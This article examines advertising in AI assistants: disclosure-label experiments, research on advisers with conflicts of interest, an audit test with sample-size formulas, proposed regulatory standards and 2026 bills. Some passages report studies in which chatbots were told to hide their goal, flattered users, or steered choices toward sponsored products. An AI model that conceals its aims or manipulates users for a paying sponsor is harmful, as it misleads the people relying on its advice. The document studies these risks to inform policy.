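Almost 98% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it, so visibility was not the problem. They learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. People who read this argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

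The label "sponsored" is more informative than "AI-generated" because it shows that someone paid, but not whether the company told the model to praise the product, play down its rivals or simply mention it. The political experiment suggests that such details matter, though it can't show which ones, because the researchers disclosed them all together. People may also be more willing to resist a political argument than a book recommendation.

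Companies have a reason to avoid this kind of disclosure, because people who saw it also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

A vaguer warning had less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users, including one warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what the 2,610 participants thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

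Making labelled advertisements easy to see can also conflict with what users want. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They tended to prefer less visible positions, and labelling the advertisement as sponsored shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. A company that followed these preferences could put the label where fewer people would read it. The 18,576 judgments record people's stated preferences, not what they noticed or bought while using an assistant.

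Audits of real products do not fill this gap. In a study published in August 2026, Emma Lurie and colleagues used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 advertisements from ChatGPT, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Simulated accounts can show what ChatGPT displays but not what people notice.

### The lack of experiments on medical and financial advertising

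None of these experiments tested a labelled advertisement in a medical or financial decision. The nearest work, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal while it discussed investment funds or health supplements, but none of the studies involved a sponsor's message or an advertising label. The model could change what people believed and did, but its effect differed between topics and between countries. Results about books or politics may therefore be a poor guide to drugs and loans.

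People act on financial advice from AI. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean workers divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation before making their final choices. The final choices of the two groups differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. At that rate, if a fund company paid to raise its fund's recommended share from 20% to 40%, people would put about another 7% of their savings into it. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

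### When human advisers disclose a conflict

Research on human advisers shows that disclosure can backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. Half of the advice from this second group carried a prominent note about how the adviser was paid.

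The jars held $18.16 on average. The table uses figures from Cain's dissertation, which reports the experiment in full.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Suggestion minus guess | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
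| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4.00. The people guessing discounted the advice by only another $2.67, so their guesses rose by $1.33.

The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because people generally undervalued the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this. Individual guesses were further off than without disclosure, because people differed in how much they discounted the advice. The increase in individual errors was statistically significant, the rise in the average guess was not, and the fall in earnings was borderline.

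The researchers suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have exaggerated to make up for how much they expected people to discount their advice. Others may have felt freer to mislead someone who had already been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up, addressed the problem of undervalued jars. In it, 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $236,000 when this conflict of interest was not disclosed and $255,000 when it was. Estimators who were told about the conflict discounted the advice more, and in the right direction, but still earned less than those who weren't told.

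FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one repeat of the house study, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and marks it as successful. Like the original study, Sah's found that disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice. Her data alone gave little or no support for the effects on the people they advised, but the two studies combined showed that disclosure left those people worse off. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people advised.

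Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers gained if someone chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people advised to take the worse draw, 52% did so when the adviser's interest was not disclosed and 81% when it was. Those who were told of the interest trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable refusing it because that might imply the adviser was corrupt.

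AI assistants probably create less of this pressure, because people can ignore a chatbot without insulting anyone. The models in the book experiment also didn't promote sponsored books much harder when labels were present, although they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. But a company could still do what the coin advisers did. If labels reduced clicks, it could rewrite the model's instructions or retrain the model to win the clicks back.

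### When disclosure has helped

Disclosure has worked better in some conditions. People in the prize-draw experiments were less likely to follow bad advice if they chose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict of interest from someone other than the adviser. A borrower who reads an assistant's answer at home already has privacy, but may not have much time to think.

A second opinion helped in the house-price research, but only when people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had a conflict of interest, and could easily see that this adviser's advice was biased. Comparing answers from two AI assistants could help in the same way with a loan that has an obviously high fee. It would work less well for heart failure drugs, where a paid recommendation can be medically sound and both assistants may recommend the same familiar brand.

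In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when clients could punish them, or when a professional norm of putting clients first was strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. In several of them, advisers knew the range that contained the right answer and gave advice outside it. Cain is defending earlier work, but the objection applies well to medicine, where a biased doctor may sincerely believe the recommended drug is best. An AI model's recommendation can be just as hard to fault.

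### Why the right correction is hard to find

Designers can make a label more visible and explain the payment more fully. It is harder for readers to allow for the payment by the right amount, because they see only the advice given after it, not the advice they would have received without it.

The effect of advertising varies a great deal, but the word "Sponsored" would look the same in every case. In the Mount Sinai experiment, advertising raised a drug's share of answers from 35% to 47.6%. If the advertisement never stopped a model from recommending the drug, it caused about 26% of the answers that recommended it, and the other 74% would have done so anyway. In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when about 20% would have done so by chance, so the promotion caused about two-thirds of those choices. For the three Claude models on which drug advertisements had no net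 effect, the right correction would be close to zero on average.

If an assistant recommended dapagliflozin beside a label like this, about one in four of the patients who received the recommendation would be getting it because of the advertisement, and about three in four would have received it anyway. No individual patient can tell which group they are in. If they all ignored the label, the first group would be following the advertisement, and if they all rejected the drug, the second group would be turning down what the model would have recommended without the advertisement.

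People may fail to allow for a bias even when they know its direction. Cain's dissertation describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the person who suggested the figure wanted an artificially high answer. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

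A "Sponsored" label on a product also doesn't cover what the model wrote about the alternatives. In the book experiment, the techniques most closely linked to choosing a sponsored book were adding doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. Qiu and Mei note a similar gap in the evidence for automatic detection, which covers advertising text inserted into answers but not subtler changes in framing.

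People can also discount advice because they wrongly think someone paid for it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes widespread speculation among ChatGPT users who believe they have seen paid placements in its answers. If OpenAI's promise holds, those users may be rejecting good advice.

A borrower can compare a $75 fee with other offers whether or not the lender paid to appear, while a patient choosing between two suitable heart failure drugs may have no single number to compare. The neutral table that Maier and colleagues tested on models could make it easier to compare loan offers, but the researchers did not test whether people would ask for one or use it well.

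## Standards proposed for assistants that carry advertising

Readers can't easily correct for a payment's influence on an answer, so most proposals place the responsibility on the company that sells the advertising. The table lists six possible rules and shows how each would apply to the person choosing a drug for diabetes and heart failure and to the person who needs $500 for rent.

| Standard | Rule | Diabetes question | Rent question |
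|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The company must disclose every paid placement where it appears | A drug maker may pay for a recommendation if the answer discloses it | A payday lender may do the same |
| Separation | Nothing that someone paid for may enter the model's context | The drug maker can't change the answer but may advertise below it | The lender can't change the answer but may advertise below it |
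| Exclusion | No advertisement may appear in a conversation that reveals illness or financial distress | No advertisement | No advertisement, if the software recognises the distress |
| Vetting | Only approved companies may advertise, and only approved products | The maker of an approved drug passes | A lender charging 391% fails if the rule caps interest |
| Loyalty | The company may not put its own or a sponsor's interests ahead of the user's | Payment may not decide between two suitable drugs | The assistant must mention asking the landlord if that is likely to be cheaper |
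| Ban on tied payment | Nobody may pay the company an amount that depends on what the assistant recommends | No payment for recommending a drug | No commission on a recommended loan |

OpenAI already applies versions of the first four standards to itself, but it can rewrite its own rules. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company changed its advertising rules four times between March and mid-August.

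### Labelling

Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island introduced a detailed labelling bill in late August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would cover companies whose assistants or AI search summaries have more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to disclose a commercial arrangement when an answer:

- mentions or recommends a product because of the arrangement, even if the user did not ask about products;
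- gives general advice that the arrangement has influenced, including by ranking products or leaving them out;
- relies on a system prompt, retrieved source or training data that a third party supplied or funded under the arrangement; or
- contains an affiliate link or referral code.

Companies would have to disclose the kind of commercial relationship behind any paid content. The disclosure would have to appear before or with the content and be visible without scrolling. Companies could not instruct a model to deny a commercial relationship when a user asks about one. They would also have to keep an internal register of their deals and let users ask whether a deal had affected any answer in the conversation.

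*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026) gives two examples of commercial influence on AI answers: medical information that favours a drug because of a commercial relationship, and financial advice that steers someone towards a sponsored loan. The bill would allow both if they were labelled. Without a label, an injured borrower could sue for their loss or up to $1,000, whichever is greater, so a company that hid a $75 payment could owe much more than it earned.

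The bill defines a commercial arrangement broadly, as any exchange of money, data or preferential access, in either direction, that influences an answer. If OpenAI paid a medical publisher for access to its journals, an answer based on them might need a disclosure, just like an answer that a drug maker had paid for. If most answers carried such notices, people would soon ignore them. The FTC could narrow the disclosure requirement in the regulations it would have to write within 180 days.

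A more basic objection is that even people who notice a label don't know how far to discount the advice, as the experiments on books and drug advertisements suggest. Labelling still helps because a company has to record a payment before disclosing it. A register would make evidence like the Practice Fusion documents easier for investigators to find.

Labels also affect models that read them. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. The operator of a loan comparison tool would therefore have a reason to omit the word "sponsored" or replace it with "recommended".

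### Keeping advertisements out of the model's context

A strict separation rule would bar anyone from paying to put content in the system prompt, search results, tool replies or saved notes. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, January 2026) went a little further, suggesting that regulators prohibit paid influence over chatbots' answers, require regular independent audits, and separate the staff who optimise advertising from those who train the model to serve users.

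In January, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask whether they had made or planned commercial agreements that would influence how their chatbots are trained or recommend products, according to his office's *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement that the company will deploy* (2026). A company could keep advertising out of a chatbot's context and still let such agreements influence its training, so a separation rule limited to the context would leave a large gap.

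Strict separation would also stop a model from helping users with advertisements they want to discuss. A borrower who sees a lender's advertisement might sensibly ask the assistant to work out the fee. An exception for such requests would solve this, provided the assistant did not remember the advertisement in later conversations.

Connected tools are harder to deal with because the assistant's company often can't tell which results someone paid for. The company could require tool operators to declare payments, and could remove tools whose operators hide them. It could also measure whether a tool's paid results change the assistant's advice.

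### The with-and-without test

The with-and-without test turns separation into a standard that an auditor can check. For every question and every user, the distribution of answers should not change when paid material is added:

P(answer | question, user, paid material) = P(answer | question, user, no paid material)

P(answer | …) is the probability that the model gives a particular answer under those conditions. The test compares how often each kind of answer appears, not the wording of individual answers.

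An auditor must first sort the answers into categories, for example by the drug recommended, the risks mentioned or whether they suggest a way to avoid borrowing. The difference between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the absolute changes in each category's share. If dapagliflozin's share rises from 35% to 48%, the share for other suitable drugs falls from 60% to 47%, and the share for unsuitable drugs stays at 5%, the difference is (13 + 13 + 0) ÷ 2 = 13 percentage points.

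Qiu and Mei warn that most existing measures detect false statements but miss omissions. An auditor who recorded only which lender an answer named would not notice that paid material had removed a suggestion to call the landlord.

The auditor also needs enough answers. For a single category, such as answers recommending one drug, the approximate number in each condition is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

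Here p is the share without paid material and d is the change the auditor wants to detect. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing had changed, the test would wrongly show a change 5% of the time. The value 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d.

Detecting a rise like the one Shryock reported from the Mount Sinai experiment, from 35% to 47.6%, takes:

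n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.126² ≈ 225 independent answers per condition

Detecting a change of 2 points takes about 8,900 answers. This is almost forty times as many as the larger change requires, because the change is 6.3 times smaller and the number of answers needed rises with the square of that ratio. The formula uses the baseline's variability for both conditions. A more exact version gives about 236 answers for the larger change.

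A change of 2 percentage points would alter 20,000 recommendations across a million such questions. The company could generate 8,900 answers cheaply, but an outside researcher might run into message limits.

These numbers apply to one question. An advertisement might have a large effect on heart failure cases and none on diabetes cases, and collecting more answers about diabetes would not reveal the effect on heart failure cases. A useful audit needs many different patients and borrowers as well as many answers for each.

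A company could also pass by testing too few answers. With 50 answers per condition, it would miss a 12.6-point change about three times in four. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to show that any change is smaller than a set limit. If the true effect were zero, showing that any change is smaller than 2 points would take about 9,700 answers per condition at the same significance level and power.

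An advertisement can improve an assistant's answers. It might correctly state that a drug's price has halved, which a good assistant should take into account. The auditor could add a third condition in which the model reads the same facts in a neutral, unpaid document. If the advertisement changes the answers more than the document does, the extra effect comes from its promotional wording or format. The drug maker would still have paid for the model to receive those facts, so a regulator would have to decide whether to allow that advantage.

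### What the test misses

The test can't detect a bias that is present in both conditions, such as the brand preferences in the Osaka study.

Training that rewards revenue creates the same problem. To detect its effect, an auditor would need a second copy of the model, trained the same way but without that reward. Training a large model twice is expensive, although the company could keep a copy from just before it added the reward. Inspecting the training records may be more practical.

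Sponsors can also influence answers through web pages. Qiu and Mei cite research in which manipulated pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a product when people asked about cameras. The model could retrieve the same pages in both conditions, so the answers would match.

Saved notes are another gap. If an earlier conversation left a lender's name in the assistant's memory, removing today's advertisement would leave it there. Auditors would have to start some simulated users with no history and follow others over several weeks.

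Passing the test also supports only a claim that advertisements do not influence the answers, not a claim that they do not influence users.

### Excluding sensitive conversations

OpenAI's software has to read a conversation to decide whether it is too sensitive for advertising. A House bill introduced in July could make that check illegal, while a Senate bill from the same month would require a similar one.

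The *People-First Chatbot Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban companies from processing a user's chats to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. OpenAI matches advertisements to conversations, so the bill would end most of ChatGPT's current advertising. It would probably also end paid recommendations within answers, because a model has to process the question to include them.

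The bill's wording is too broad in one respect. Read literally, it would ban checking a chat for signs of illness or hardship even when the company does so to withhold advertisements. The person short of rent would lose that protection, while the company could still show advertisements it chose without reading the chat. A lender's advertisement could then appear below the rent question by chance. An exception for decisions to withhold advertisements would fix this.

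The text comes from a model bill by three advocacy groups. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) object that Meta already uses chats to target advertisements. Legislators in seven states introduced versions of the model bill this year, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*.

The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly and Jim Justice, would require assistants to recognise when someone wants personalised guidance on a "high-stakes decision". Despite its name, the bill protects users of all ages. Choosing a heart failure drug clearly counts. Borrowing $500 is less certain, because the financial decisions it covers are moving, investing or disposing of money and disclosing financial information. Filling in a loan application could count, because it discloses financial information, if the consequences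 were significant.

Under the bill, companies could use high-stakes conversations only for a few purposes, such as providing the service and preventing fraud. Users could consent to some other uses of ordinary conversations, but not of high-stakes ones. Advertising is not among the permitted purposes, so a company apparently could not use a high-stakes conversation to choose an advertisement. But the bill does not mention advertising directly, and a company could still show an advertisement it had chosen in another way.

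The NYU Stern article expresses doubt that software can recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The doubt is reasonable, but the software doesn't need to be precise if it errs mostly by blocking advertisements unnecessarily. A company could keep advertisements out of every conversation that mentions a disease, a medicine, a debt or a loan. It would lose revenue from many harmless questions, but people would see few advertisements when they were most vulnerable.

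### Vetting advertisers

Vetting advertisements helps the borrower more than the patient. Since 2016, Google has banned advertisements for loans that are due within 60 days and, in the United States, for personal loans that cost 36% a year or more. The two-week loan at 391% breaks both rules. Dapagliflozin would pass almost any check, since regulators have approved it and it suits many people with heart failure.

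An approved product can still be wrong for the person who sees the advertisement. A loan at 30% interest may be a bad choice for someone whose landlord would wait two weeks for the rent without charging a fee. Vetting can't prevent this because it happens before anyone asks a question.

Vetting lenders is reliable because it doesn't depend on a model following instructions or a user noticing a label. It also protects borrowers who reveal no hardship, whom an exclusion rule would probably miss. An interest cap is easy to check, so any rule that allows lenders to advertise in an assistant should include one.

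### A duty of loyalty

The best-known proposal for a duty of loyalty in technology is *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin. Balkin argued that some digital companies resemble doctors and lawyers. People have to trust these companies with personal information, know little about how the companies use it, and can't easily check. The companies also encourage this trust. Balkin concluded that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, and called them information fiduciaries.

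Balkin thought the duties of a search engine or social network should be narrower than a doctor's, because users know that free services have to earn money. The company could sell advertisements but could not manipulate or betray the people who relied on it.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors can't be fully loyal to both users and shareholders if the company earns more by showing users more advertisements. Most large US technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen also worried that a vague duty to users would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting targeted advertising or breaking up dominant companies.

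Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so if Congress created a duty to users, obeying it would not wrong the shareholders. Andrew Tuch made a similar case in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020). Many investment firms have shareholders and still owe a fiduciary duty to their clients.

These replies largely answer the legal objection but not the practical one. A company that depends on advertising would keep trying to interpret its duty as narrowly as possible, and courts would have to decide case by case what loyalty required. Investment firms face similar temptations, and the studies of commissions show that legal duties have not always kept advice impartial.

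The legal objection is even weaker for AI companies that are public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. However, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so users can't.

A duty of loyalty also suits an assistant better than it suits a social network. Balkin was mainly concerned with how companies use personal data, but an assistant gives advice, which fiduciary duties have traditionally covered. The Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King applies this idea directly to AI companies.

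For the person short of rent, a duty of loyalty would require more than any of the other standards. An assistant that named the two cheapest lenders without being paid to do so would satisfy the rules on labelling and tied payment. It might still breach the duty of loyalty if the company had designed it to ignore options that earn the company nothing, such as asking the landlord for more time. The duty adds less for the diabetes patient, since recommending either drug could be loyal as long as payment did not determine the choice.

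Some of the new bills could weaken a user's claim that a company owed them loyalty. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require assistants to tell users facing high-stakes decisions not to rely on the answer alone. The advice is sensible, but a company could cite the warning to argue that nobody reasonably expected its loyalty. A legislature could prevent this by stating that disclaimers do not cancel the duty of loyalty.

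### Banning payment tied to advice

Under a ban on tied payment, an AI company could charge subscriptions and sell separate advertisements, but it could not accept money that rises when its assistant recommends a drug or a loan. The ban would remove the incentive such payments create without requiring a court to judge the advice. Britain applies a similar rule to investment advice, and US kickback law comes close to it for drugs that Medicare covers.

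A sponsor could try to get around the ban with a flat fee. For example, a lender might pay $10 million a year for separate advertisements and renew the contract only if the assistant kept recommending its loans. The ban would therefore have to cover any payment that the assistant's company could expect to lose by changing its advice. Regulators would need access to contracts and emails, like those that linked payments to positions in LendEDU's rankings.

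The ban also doesn't apply to unpaid bias or a company's preference for its own products. A lender's assistant could recommend the lender's own loans without receiving a commission. A loyalty rule would cover that case, so the two rules work better together.

### The case for advertising

As OpenAI argues, advertising pays for answers that some people could not otherwise afford. If an advertising ban led a company to cut free messages sharply, the people it was meant to protect would lose the most. For instance, after Britain ended commissions for financial advisers, many people with small savings went without advice.

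Advertised offers can also be useful to the user. A credit union that lends at 15% would like to reach the same borrower as the payday lender. A new generic drug may need advertising even more, because models recommend familiar brands more often.

Bans can raise prices as well. In *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972), the economist Lee Benham found that Americans paid about 25% more for glasses, on average, in states that restricted advertising. The states may have differed in other ways, and glasses are easier to compare than drugs, but the study is a reason not to assume that patients gain when advertisements disappear.

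These arguments support labelled advertising more than paid placements within answers. The credit union can reach the borrower with a labelled ad below the answer without changing what the model advises. A company can also fund free answers about health and debt with advertising on other topics. Anthropic offers a free version of Claude without advertisements, so free access does not always depend on them, though its limits may matter to people who need a lot of help.

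A company that opposes a ban could help settle the question by publishing how much it earns from health and finance conversations and how many free messages that money pays for.

### What US free speech law allows

The First Amendment limits what the government may ban, but it doesn't stop companies from setting their own rules. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. It set out four questions for restrictions on commercial speech:

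1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of misleading claims? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

A paid recommendation presented as impartial advice would probably fail the first question and lose its protection. A labelled recommendation for a legal loan would pass, so a government that banned it would have to justify the ban under the other three questions.

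Required labels are easier to defend. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) allows the government to require advertisers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "This lender paid to appear here" fits that description well, but a notice on every answer that drew on a licensed journal might be harder to justify.

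*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is a greater obstacle to rules on the use of chats. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed. Drug companies could not use the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but researchers and others could still obtain them. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it, and held that the state could not restrict speech just because it was persuasive.

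A law that banned the use of chats for advertising but allowed other commercial uses would closely resemble Vermont's. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law, which allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, would have been easier to defend. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act has a roughly similar structure for high-stakes conversations, so it may be easier to defend than a rule aimed only at advertisers.

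The Court has sometimes accepted limits that protect people in distress. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), it upheld a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days after an accident before offering their services by mail to victims and their relatives. Florida supported the rule with evidence of public complaints. Two years earlier, in *Edenfield v. Fane*, the Court had struck down Florida's ban on accountants approaching potential clients in person, partly because the state had shown no real harm.

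A government that wanted to keep advertisements away from sick or indebted users would need evidence to justify the restriction legally. The lack of experiments on how labelled advertisements affect medical and financial decisions weakens both the legal and the scientific case for one.

Rules about the answers themselves are less certain to be upheld, because courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. In testimony on a Maryland chatbot bill, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) warned that regulating every output that "relates to" certain topics would probably be unconstitutionally broad, though it was addressing chatbot outputs in general, not advertising. A ban on tied payment avoids some of this difficulty because it regulates the money and leaves the company free to recommend any drug or lender.

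### Where the 2026 proposals stand

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Some would ban companies from using people's chatbot inputs for advertising, according to the forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (March 2026).

A Utah law in force since May 2025 requires mental health chatbots to label advertisements and disclose any sponsorship (Utah Legislature, 2025). It also bars their operators from using a person's input to decide whether to show an advertisement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). The Kentucky Legislature (2026) has considered a similar bill. In Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would prohibit targeted advertising based on minors' personal data.

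| Proposal or law | Standard | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | Labelling | Paid recommendations stay legal |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Exclusion of all chats from advertising decisions | Might also stop checks for sensitive chats |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Exclusion, through limits on the use of high-stakes chats | No direct rule on advertising |
| CHATBOT Act | Exclusion of minors' data from targeting | The advertising rule does not cover adults' data |
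| Utah's law and Kentucky's bill | Labelling; Utah also excludes user input | Mental health chatbots only |
| NYU Stern's proposals | Separation, with audits | An article, not a bill |

Regulators and professional bodies have concentrated on risks other than advertising. Britain's FCA urged AI providers in October to clarify the limits of their financial guidance, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). This resembles ad labelling, but it covers what the assistant can do rather than who paid. The American Medical Association asked federal lawmakers in April for stronger safeguards on chatbots used in mental health, Fierce Healthcare reported in *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*.

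Magaziner's bill is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10146 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
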